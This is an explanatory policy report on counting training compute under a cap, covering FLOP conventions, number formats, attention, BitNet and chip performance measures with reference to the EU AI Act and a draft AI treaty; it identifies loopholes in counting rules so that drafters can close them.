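# Counting operations under a training-compute cap: number formats, sparsity and hardware utilization

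## What is being counted and the two ways to count it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the form in which computers usually hold numbers with a fractional part). The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP. Regulators and treaty drafters are interested in training compute because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training starts, and it rises with cost, so a limit mainly affects the few developers who spend the most. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give these reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Union. They also warn that training compute now corresponds less closely to capability, because developers gain a good deal from methods other than one long initial training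 run.

A treaty that caps training compute would forbid training runs above some number of operations. The treaty also needs to define how operations are counted, because two honest engineers can report different totals for the same run. For example, one might count an 8-bit multiplication as half an operation, or include calculations that the chips did twice, while the other does not.

### The texts that set out counting rules

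No treaty capping training compute appears to be in force as of December 2026. The closest law is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider may still train such a model, but must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The counting rules behind that threshold are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who counts differently takes a risk. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the enforcement powers, and Legal 500's *The EU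 AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) confirms that the power to fine these providers now applies.

The July 2025 edition of the guidelines appears to be current as of December 2026, although the Commission promised to review it as practice and technology change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) described the July 2025 text as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), carries the July 2025 date and offers the text in all 24 official languages. A client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 2026 (April in one passage, July in another). But it reports the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text for deciding whether a model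 is general-purpose, so an error in the year seems likelier than a new edition.

The study by Erben and colleagues is part of the same effort. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, assembled a pool of 15 outside experts, who wrote six studies and gave input on the guidelines. The study has no legal standing, and the JRC notes that the opinions in it are the authors' own. It is still useful to a drafter because it explains its reasoning, while the guidelines mostly state rules, and because it departs from them in places.

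The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, set out the industry's position earlier, in its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The brief's recommendations are voluntary. The Forum attributes them to "expert consensus", though its members are among the firms that a cap would restrain.

Only one of the four texts was written with a cap in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above one compute threshold and monitors those above a lower one. The draft is an illustration and is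 not in force. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### A total and a speed

FLOP is a quantity, like kilometres driven. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed, and it describes chips. The Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format. Careless abbreviation can confuse the two. Mayer Brown writes both "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" for the total, but many engineers read "FLOPS" as a speed. Older papers also use the petaflop-day, which looks like a speed but is a total. It is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, just under 10^20.

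A treaty may well need to limit both total operations and speed. Scher and colleagues limit training by total operations, but they limit unmonitored hardware by speed, to the equivalent of 16 H100s. The speed limit backs up the limit on totals. Sixteen H100s at full peak perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft's prohibition starts. A real run would take considerably longer because chips do not sustain their peak.

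### Counting from the model

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers. Training repeats a two-part cycle many times. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each token's list by one matrix after another to predict the next token, then measures the error by comparing the prediction with the token that actually came next. In the backward pass, it works back through the same matrices to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

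Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication, which makes it easy to count. A layer that turns a list of *N* numbers into a list of *M* numbers has *N* × *M* parameters. To produce each output, the computer multiplies every input by its own parameter and adds the products. Each parameter is therefore used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token.

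In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the research organisation Epoch AI counts the remaining operations as one addition per output for a constant called the bias, and about one more operation per output for a simple function that the layer applies at the end. These add little to the total. In one example, a pair of layers expands a list of 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and shrinks it back. The pair has about 8.4 million parameters and requires about 16.8 million operations per token, while the remaining operations total roughly 10,000.

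The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass because each layer needs two results. One is the effect of each parameter on the error, which the computer gets by combining the error signal from the layer above with the layer's forward-pass inputs. The other is the error signal for the layer below, which it gets by multiplying the incoming signal by the layer's parameters. Each requires a matrix multiplication about as large as the forward one, at 2 operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter.

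There are small exceptions. The lowest layer has no layer below it to pass an error signal to, so it skips that calculation, as Epoch AI notes. The parameters are adjusted only once per batch of tokens, so with large batches the operations for that step become negligible. If a developer freezes some parameters, meaning training no longer changes them, each takes 4 operations per token, according to Erben and colleagues, because the computer doesn't have to work out how to adjust it. A forward pass alone takes only 2. This lower count applies when a model generates text for later use as training data, because there is no backward pass.

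For ordinary training, with *P* parameters and *D* tokens, the steps add up as follows:

- forward pass: 2 × *P* operations per token
- backward pass: 4 × *P* operations per token
- whole run: *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

This is the architecture-based method, which the JRC study calls "parameter-based". The European Commission works through several examples in its annex without naming the models. Model A is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Each token takes 7.6 billion operations in the forward pass and 15.2 billion in the backward pass, or 22.8 billion in total. Over all the tokens, that comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, somewhat below the 10^23 threshold in the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model.

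The formula is an approximation, and its main omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. The compute needed for that step grows with the length of the text as well as with the size of the model. Erben and colleagues checked how much this omission matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mainly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of around 6%. They advise using a more detailed formula if models are ever trained mostly on passages above 100,000 tokens.

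The European Commission tries to guard against the same problem, but its safeguard does not seem to work. A footnote limits the shortcut to "large" models, defined as those with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, the length that worries the JRC's experts, one twelfth is about 11,000, so any language model with billions of parameters passes the test, even if it was trained entirely on passages that long. The footnote presumably should refer to the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In a standard design, the matrix work per layer grows with about twelve times the square of the width, and the attention work grows with the width times the text length. The ratio of attention work to matrix work is therefore the text length divided by twelve times the width. A treaty drafter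 who uses the Commission's formula should leave out the footnote.

Some models also do not use every parameter on every token, and for these the choice of *P* becomes a question of its own.

### Counting from the chips

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines. The European Commission writes it as *C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*, where

- *N* is the number of chips (here no longer the width of a layer);
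- *L* is the time for which they ran, in seconds;
- *H* is the peak throughput of one chip in FLOP/s, averaged by number of chips if the developer mixes types;
- *U* is utilization, the share of that peak which the chips achieved on average.

Where the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Utilization is well below 100% because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. A single H100 running at full peak would take about two years and five months to perform Model A's total operations, while a thousand H100s at 40% utilization would take a little over two days.

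*U* also tends to involve guesswork. Model B in the Commission's annex generates images, and its developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission takes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilization, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. Older guidance from Epoch AI suggests 40% for networks other than large language models. At 40%, Model B comes to 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the criterion that the Commission used Model B to help justify. The Frontier Model Forum describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak operations, with no utilization factor. Taken literally, that gives an upper bound, which is about 1.7 to 5 times too high over the utilization range that Erben and colleagues give.

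The first method requires an inspector to know the number of parameters and tokens, which developers often treat as trade secrets. The second, the hardware method, requires chip counts, hours and utilization, some of which the data centre's operator may be able to supply. The hardware method also works for unusual training procedures because it counts everything the chips did, but for that reason it cannot separate operations that a treaty counts from those it exempts. It also misses any work done on somebody else's machines.

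In principle, the two methods should give the same result. Erben and colleagues found similar totals for models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both, and they cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two even when some inputs were guesses. A factor of two is tolerable for research but large for a run close to a legal limit. The European Commission lets providers choose the method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable, and the hardware method a reasonable first screen.

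### Number formats

A chip's peak throughput *H* depends on the format of the numbers it multiplies. A number format is a rule for writing a number in a fixed number of bits. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the mantissa bits hold the significant digits. For example, 6.5 is +1.625 × 2^2. More exponent bits widen the range of sizes the format can express, and more mantissa bits make the steps between neighbouring values smaller.

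FP16 divides its 16 bits into 1 for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa, and has a maximum value of 65,504. BF16 splits its 16 bits into 1, 8 and 7, which gives it a much wider range but coarser steps. FP8 has two common versions, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits and the other with 5 and 2. The version with 3 mantissa bits can hold 6.5 exactly, while the other has to round it to 6 or 7. FP4 in its usual form has 1 sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, enough for only 15 distinct values, the largest of which is 6. INT8 has no exponent and stores whole numbers from −128 to 127. The software keeps a separate scale factor, so 6.5 might be stored as 65 with a scale factor of 0.1.

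Developers accept the coarser steps because short numbers take less memory and the chip can multiply more of them at once. According to Erben and colleagues, FP8 typically doubles the peak throughput of FP16. The hardware-based method therefore requires the peak for the format the run used. The architecture-based formula has no term for format, so Model A's total is 7.5 × 10^22 whether its developer trained in 16 bits or 8, unless a rule assigns the formats different weights.

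Most large training runs mix number formats. The matrix multiplications use 16 or 8 bits, while the chips often do smaller steps in 32 bits for stability. Erben and colleagues consider those 32-bit steps a negligible part of the total. INT8 is more awkward for a drafter because multiplying two integers is, strictly speaking, not a floating-point operation.

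## Deciding which arithmetic counts as an operation

The formula *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D* counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, makes no distinction between integers and floating-point numbers, and covers only the work that uses the model's parameters. If a treaty leaves these choices open, a developer close to the limit has a reason to choose the ones that give the lowest count.

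### One multiplication and one addition

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition to a running total. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these pairs. The figure of 2 operations per parameter in the forward pass counts the multiplication and the addition separately, but some authors count the pair as one operation. The practical guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* attributes the most common factor-of-two discrepancy between papers to this difference.

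The confusion arises partly because chips usually carry out the multiplication and addition as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add. Epoch AI found that some profilers (tools that measure what a program does on a chip) count that instruction as one operation. Epoch AI counts two, because chip manufacturers do. Nvidia, for example, calculates a chip's peak speed as the number of cores times the clock frequency times two, and attributes the factor of two to the fused instruction. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's rules for its database of AI models, also counts two operations for each multiply-accumulate that a developer reports.

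Counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two would cut Model A's total from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^22 and double the size of the run a developer could fit under a cap. Mixing the two conventions is harder to spot. The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. If a developer counts each one in the run as a single operation and divides by that peak, a true utilization of 40% comes out as 20%, which is still within the normal range for language models.

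A treaty also shouldn't define the count as a profiler's output. Epoch AI tried Nvidia's Nsight and the profilers built into PyTorch, a common programming framework, and none met its requirements for measuring training. Measuring only the forward pass worked, but most tools gave wrong results when the backward pass was included. These tests are several years old, and the tools may have improved.

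EU law is vaguer than the practice. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this definition counts a multiply-accumulate as three operations: the multiplication, the addition and the assignment that stores the new running total. Model A's total would rise by half to 1.1 × 10^23, which is above the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. The Commission plainly doesn't intend this, since the formula in its guidelines has a coefficient of 6, not 9, but those guidelines, unlike the Act, aren't binding.

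### Integers and floating-point numbers

Executive Order 14110, the US order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The forum user academia_hack quotes the clause in *What's with floating point operations and AI regulations?*. The same phrase appears in the California Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, an earlier bill that failed, and in California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 such operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

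It is easy to drop "integer" from "integer or floating-point operations". A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 reproduces a statement that gives the threshold as 10^26 "floating point operations (FLOPs)". The omission is harmless in a summary, but Article 51 of the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, and its wording is legally binding.

Taken literally, the narrower wording would exclude most of the operations in a run that uses integer arithmetic. In the two-layer example from the previous section, everything except matrix multiplication came to about 0.06% of the operations. If a developer did all the matrix multiplications in INT8 and the rest in floating point, a run of 10^26 operations would count as roughly 6 × 10^22. Training entirely in integers is difficult, so using them for only part of the run is more realistic. If the forward pass used integers and the backward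 pass stayed in floating point, two of every six operations would not count, and a run of 1.4 × 10^25 operations would count as 9.3 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold.

The Commission could argue against such a count. Article 3 describes floating-point numbers as typically consisting of "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". An INT8 value with a scale factor can fit that description: 65 with a scale factor of 0.1 is 65 × 10^−1. The developer could reply that software normally picks an arbitrary scale factor, such as 0.073, to suit the largest value present. The Commission has a stronger argument in its guidelines, under which providers should account as a general rule for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines' rule on number formats helps less, because it requires equal counting "independently of floating-point precision",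 and an integer has no floating-point precision.

Industry practice already counts integer operations. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting all numerical operations the same way and mentions integer operations specifically, while Epoch AI reports integer operations for older models that relied on them. A treaty drafter has no obvious reason to use the narrower phrase "floating-point operations".

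The wider phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", creates a smaller problem because it also covers integer operations outside the model's arithmetic, such as computing memory addresses and counting loop iterations. Nobody totals these operations, and they have no bearing on capability. The phrase therefore works only if the text also limits the count to the model's own arithmetic.

### Matrix multiplications or everything

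Erben and colleagues recommend that developers who calculate operations from the model's architecture count matrix multiplications and leave out the small steps between them. The hardware-based method includes those steps by default, so the two methods give slightly different counts even with perfect inputs.

The Frontier Model Forum sets a tolerance instead. It accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and suggests that these may include ignoring

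- the embedding, a table in which the computer looks up the list of numbers for each token;
- bias additions;
- layer normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to keep its values in a stable range;
- residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output;
- the gating networks of mixture-of-experts models, which choose the sub-networks for each token.

Epoch AI counts an embedding lookup as zero operations because it involves no multiplication. But the entries in the embedding table are parameters, and the Commission's formula defines *P* as the total number of parameters, so it includes 6 operations per token for each entry. This adds only about 0.5% for Llama 3.1 405B. In a small model with a large vocabulary, the table can be a substantial share of the parameters, although some models also use it in a real matrix multiplication at the output.

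A 5% tolerance seems reasonable for the steps on the Forum's list, but less so under a cap. Apart from the embedding, omissions always lower the total, so they don't cancel out as random errors would. And 5% of a 10^24 cap is 5 × 10^22 operations, two thirds of Model A's entire training run. The developer also has to estimate what the shortcut leaves out before claiming the tolerance. The Commission's guidelines allow a much looser margin of 30%, but they do so for cases where compute is genuinely hard to estimate, such as when training is still under way. A drafter could treat known omissions more strictly than unknown quantities.

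### Attention

Attention is the one large item that the short formula leaves out. In each layer, the computer first calculates three new lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. These calculations use parameters, so the formula includes them. Two further steps use no parameters:

1. The computer compares the token's query with the key of each token in the passage, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.
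2. It uses the resulting scores as weights and adds up the values of all those tokens.

For a model of width *w* and a passage of *T* tokens, each of the two attention steps takes about 2 × *w* × *T* operations per token, or about 4 × *w* × *T* in total. Models usually split attention into parallel parts called heads, which doesn't change the total. Epoch AI writes the same term as 2 × *H* × *L* × (*D* + *N*), for *H* heads, a passage of *L* tokens, and lists of *D* and *N* numbers per head. *D* and *N* are normally both *w* / *H*, so the expression equals 4 × *w* × *L*.

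A standard layer of width *w* has about 12 × *w*^2 parameters and so takes 24 × *w*^2 operations per token in the forward pass. Attention over a context of *T* tokens increases the short formula's total by a fraction *T* / (6 × *w*). This fraction holds for the whole run because the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass for both attention and the parameters.

Causal masking complicates the count. Because the model has to predict the next token, masking lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens during training, which rules out almost half of the comparisons in a passage. A simple program calculates every comparison and discards the forbidden ones, while a better program skips most of the forbidden ones. Attention adds *T* / (12 × *w*), the ratio used earlier to correct the Commission's footnote, if the rule counts only the permitted comparisons, and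 twice as much if it counts all of them.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the short formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP for that run. The model has a width of 16,384. The table adds attention to that count for three cases, the middle one being Meta's approximate mix, with 5% of the tokens in the long passages.

| Passage length | Total, permitted half only | Total, whole grid |
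|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens throughout | 3.95 × 10^25 (+4%) | 4.11 × 10^25 (+8%) |
| Meta's approximate mix | 4.07 × 10^25 (+7%) | 4.34 × 10^25 (+15%) |
| 131,072 tokens throughout | 6.3 × 10^25 (+67%) | 8.8 × 10^25 (+133%) |

The detailed count by Erben and colleagues, 4.06 × 10^25, almost exactly matches the figure for Meta's mix that counts only the permitted half of the grid, so they probably used that convention. Counting the whole grid would have raised the total by another 7% without any change to the run.

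Even the lower count differs from the short formula's result by more than the 5% the Forum allows, so a developer following its rule could not use the formula for this run. If Meta had used only passages of 8,192 tokens, the formula's result would have been within 5% of the count for the permitted half of the grid, but not of the count for the whole grid.

The published advice on when to switch to a detailed formula is too loose for a cap. At the 100,000 tokens that Erben and colleagues suggest, attention already adds 51% for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B and about 200% for a model with a width of 4,096, counting only the permitted half of the attention grid. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* describes attention as a small correction for passages shorter than twelve times the width. But at that length, attention equals all the other work if only the permitted half counts, and is double the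 other work by the guide's own whole-grid formula.

A limit tied to the width would work better. If only the permitted half is counted, attention reaches 5% of the short formula's total when the average passage is 0.6 times the width, or about 9,800 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. A treaty could require the detailed formula above that ratio. Counting the permitted half seems the better convention, since it covers what the model requires and gives the same count whatever software the developer uses. Counting the whole grid is more cautious, but it includes operations that efficient software skips.

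### Arithmetic with almost no multiplication

Some models avoid ordinary multiplication almost entirely. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of a language model's weights (the parameters in its matrices) with +1 or −1. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a sign, so each output becomes a string of additions and subtractions. For a layer that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, an ordinary model needs about 4.2 million multiplications and as many additions per token. By the paper's formulas, BitNet needs about 5,100 multiplications, all for rescaling, and still about 4.2 million additions. If sign flips don't count as operations, the total falls by about half.

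That is the saving in the forward pass. Wang and colleagues kept the gradients, the error signals of the backward pass, in high precision. They also kept a high-precision copy of each weight, which training adjusts and from which the computer derives the +1 or −1. The coefficient for training under an equal count therefore depends on how the chips do the work:

- If they multiply by +1 and −1 like any other number, it is 6, as usual.
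- If they use additions alone in the forward pass, it is 5.
- If they also use additions alone when passing the error signal through the weights to the layer below, it is 4. The remaining calculation, the effect of each parameter on the error, doesn't involve the weights and needs real multiplications.

*Matmul or No Matmul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) points out that 1-bit LLMs have to keep attention in higher precision to maintain their performance, so attention doesn't benefit from 1-bit arithmetic.

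Erben and colleagues arrive at a far lower coefficient, 0.16. They start from BitNet's estimated energy use for a model with 30 billion parameters on chips made with a 7-nanometre process. The ordinary 16-bit model uses 5.21 units of energy for multiplications and 2.45 for additions, a total of 7.66. BitNet uses 0.06 and 0.14, a total of 0.20. The ratio is 38.3, and 6 divided by 38.3 is 0.16. (Erben and colleagues give the unit as picojoules where the BitNet paper has joules, but the ratio is the same.)

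This doesn't fit Erben and colleagues' own rules. The annex to their study recommends counting all operations equally regardless of precision, and their discussion of BitNet recommends counting the operations actually performed. Energy use doesn't measure the number of operations under either rule. By the BitNet paper's figures for single operations, a 32-bit multiplication and addition together use about 3.4 times as much energy as their 16-bit equivalents. Erben and colleagues count the two pairs as equal, so it is hard to see why energy should determine the count for BitNet alone.

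The calculation would have a second problem even if a treaty counted energy, because the energy figures are for running a finished model (inference) on 512 tokens, which involves only a forward pass. Erben and colleagues say in their footnote that 0.16 is for inference, yet they get it by dividing the training coefficient of 6, and their main text presents it in a discussion of cumulative training compute. If only the forward pass uses 38.3 times less energy, its coefficient falls from 2 to 0.05 and the backward pass stays at 4, for a total of about 4.05.

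An energy-based coefficient would also keep changing. The same method gives 0.21 for BitNet with 6.7 billion parameters, and 0.19 for the 30-billion version on older 45-nanometre chips. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) describes a later version with weights of −1, 0 and +1 and claims a 71.4-fold energy saving on matrix multiplication, which would lower the coefficient to 0.08.

The choice could decide whether a run is legal. For a BitNet model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, a coefficient of 6 gives a total of 1.8 × 10^24 and a coefficient of 4 gives 1.2 × 10^24. Both exceed 10^24, the level at which the MIRI draft's prohibition starts. A coefficient of 0.16 gives 4.8 × 10^22, about a twentieth of that level. Such a discount would make sense if BitNet models were much weaker than ordinary models of the same size, but Wang and colleagues report that the gap to 16-bit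 models narrowed with scale. Their tests stop at 30 billion parameters and they are assessing their own method, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Wang and colleagues consider FLOP estimates inapplicable to 1-bit models because integer arithmetic makes up most of the computation. Read literally, Article 51 would not count the integer additions in BitNet's forward pass.

A drafter can avoid most of these disputes by counting one multiplication and one addition each time the model applies a parameter to an input, however the chip computes the result. BitNet's coefficient is then 6. This rule departs from the advice to count the operations actually performed and overstates the arithmetic somewhat, but an inspector doesn't have to determine whether a chip multiplied by −1 or flipped a sign.

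## Weighting operations by number format

After deciding which arithmetic counts, a treaty's drafters must decide whether an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. The choice can change the reported total by a factor of two to four for a developer who trains mostly in short formats.

### Three counting rules

Take a run of *n* operations on numbers that are *b* bits long. A treaty could count it in any of these ways:

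- The equal count is *C* = *n*. The Frontier Model Forum, the European Commission and Erben and colleagues all use it.
- The bit-weighted count is *C* = *n* × *b* / 16, so an 8-bit operation counts as a half and a 32-bit operation as two. None of those three applies it to training runs, but it follows the logic of Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed used in US export controls.
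- The higher-of-two count is *C* = max(*n*, *n* × *e*), where *e* is the number of FP16 operations equivalent to one operation in the format used. Scher and colleagues put this rule in Article II of their draft treaty.

The table shows how the rules apply to a run of 10^24 operations, the most the draft treaty would allow, if "equivalent" means equivalent in bit length.

| Format | Equal count | Bit-weighted count | Higher-of-two count |
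|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| FP16 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| FP8 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| FP4 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

For formats of 16 bits or fewer, the higher-of-two count is the same as the equal count. The two differ only for longer formats.

A rule that uses bit length also has to specify which length counts, because one operation can involve several. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) explains that chips usually multiply short numbers but keep the running total in a longer format, so that rounding errors don't build up. In FP4 training on Nvidia's chips, the inputs have 4 bits and the running total has 32. If a rule weighted the multiplication and the addition separately, the pair would count as 0.25 + 2 = 2.25 operations instead of 0.5. The definition of TPP avoids this by using only the bit length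 of the multiplication's inputs.

The two inputs may also differ in length. P3109, a draft standard under review by the engineering body IEEE, requires conforming chips or software to multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers. A treaty could weight such a multiplication by the longer input.

Scale factors are a smaller complication. NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, gives each block of 16 values a shared 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per value. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), a study of training with weights of very few bits, includes this overhead in its figures for average precision. With the overhead included, 10^24 operations in NVFP4 would count as 2.8 × 10^23 instead of 2.5 × 10^23. It seems simpler to ignore scale factors, as long as this is stated in the text.

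### What "equivalent" means in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues don't define "equivalent operations", and "equivalent" has at least four plausible meanings. The table shows the operation count each meaning would give for a run of 10^23 operations in FP32.

| Basis of equivalence | 16-bit operations per FP32 operation | Counted total |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on capability | about 1 | about 10^23 |
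| Bit length | 2 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Energy | about 5 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Speed on an H100 | about 15 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

The energy figure comes from 7-nanometre chip measurements that Lemieux and Overton reproduce. A multiplication and an addition together take 1,690 femtojoules in FP32 and 320 in BF16. The speed figure comes from comparing two parts of the H100. Its tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication, peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, while its ordinary cores peak at about 67 trillion in FP32.

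Only the last reading would make the run illegal. Its result would also depend on which part of the chip the developer used. The tensor cores can process FP32 numbers after shortening them to a format called TF32, at about half the FP16 speed, so the same run would count as 2 × 10^23. TF32's bit weight could be either 1.2 or 2, because the format uses 19 bits per number for multiplication but takes up 32 bits in memory.

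Few large language models do their matrix multiplications in full FP32, so the ambiguity probably matters most for smaller scientific models, and it is easy to remove. Bit length is the most practical basis for weighting operations, because it doesn't change when a manufacturer releases a new chip.

### Total Processing Performance

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × the bit length of the inputs. An H100 does about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,824. In FP8 the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP hardly changes. A regulator can therefore rate an H100 without knowing which of the two formats its owner will use.

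(The number 15,824 appears twice in the draft treaty with different meanings. It is the TPP of one H100 and also the combined FP16 speed of sixteen, in trillions of FLOP/s, because FP16 happens to have 16 bits.)

This works only when a chip's speed is inversely proportional to the bit length of its numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) lists speeds relative to BF16 for two later chips, the GB200 (Blackwell) and the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra). Multiplying each relative speed by the bit length gives a figure proportional to TPP.

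| Format | GB200 speed | GB200 speed × bits | GB300 speed | GB300 speed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 8-bit | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| 6-bit | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 16 | 6 | 24 |

On the GB200, TPP is the same at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but on the GB300 it is 50% higher in FP4 than in BF16. Such a jump is possible partly because, as Lemieux and Overton note, the circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their number of significant digits. Halving that number therefore lets a designer fit in more than twice as many multipliers. Inspectors would have to repeat the check for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and for every later chip.

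The draft treaty doesn't specify which format to use when a chip's TPP differs between formats. Sixteen H100s, its limit on unmonitored hardware, would need two years at full FP16 speed to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. A group of GB300s with the same total BF16 speed as those H100s could perform that many FP4 operations in about four months. If inspectors rated the GB300s by their FP4 TPP, the permitted group would be a third smaller and would need about six months. A separate limit on memory might restrict the group further. A treaty that uses TPP should take the highest value among the formats a chip supports.

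### Does the format affect capability?

The argument for counting operations equally in every number format assumes that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations, not their format. The Frontier Model Forum considers the total number of operations the primary driver of capabilities. Erben and colleagues write that, for the same number of operations, an FP32 model performs only marginally better than an FP16 one. Neither cites an experiment for this, and neither names a format with lower precision than FP8. Developers can now train in FP4, so the claim needs to be tested at that precision.

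Earlier research gave some reason for doubt. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) proposed that training in lower precision reduces a model's "effective parameter count", which has the same effect as making the model smaller. They also suggested that training a larger model in lower precision may be the best use of a given amount of compute.

*QuEST* (2025) builds the same idea into a standard formula for a model's loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce:

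loss = *E* + *A* / (*N* × *eff*)^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The multiplier *eff* depends on the number format and the rounding method, and the researchers estimate it and the other constants from experiments. With the *QuEST* method, training remained stable even with 1-bit weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers), and the best trade-off was at about 4 bits. In *1-Bit Wonder*, the multiplier rises with the number of bits per weight but levels off towards 1. If that is right, each extra bit adds less than the one before, and weighting operations in proportion to their bits, as *b* / 16 does, would penalise the step from 8 bits to 16 far more than the gain in capability justifies.

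#### The FP4 and FP8 experiments

The largest direct comparison is the one in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once mainly in FP4 and once in FP8. By the short formula each run took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. For most of the run the FP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% at the end. The test scores were mixed:

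| Test | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

Programming is the one area where FP4 was consistently behind. Nvidia suspects noise, because the MBPP+ score fell only at the last measurement.

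An undated post on Nvidia's developer site adds a comparison with BF16. Nvidia trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and an internal design, on 1 trillion tokens. It trained Llama 3 8B on two different datasets. These are the averages of the four test scores in the post:

| Model and data | BF16 | FP8 | MXFP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, public data | 61.0 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
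| Llama 3 8B, Nvidia's data | 61.9 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
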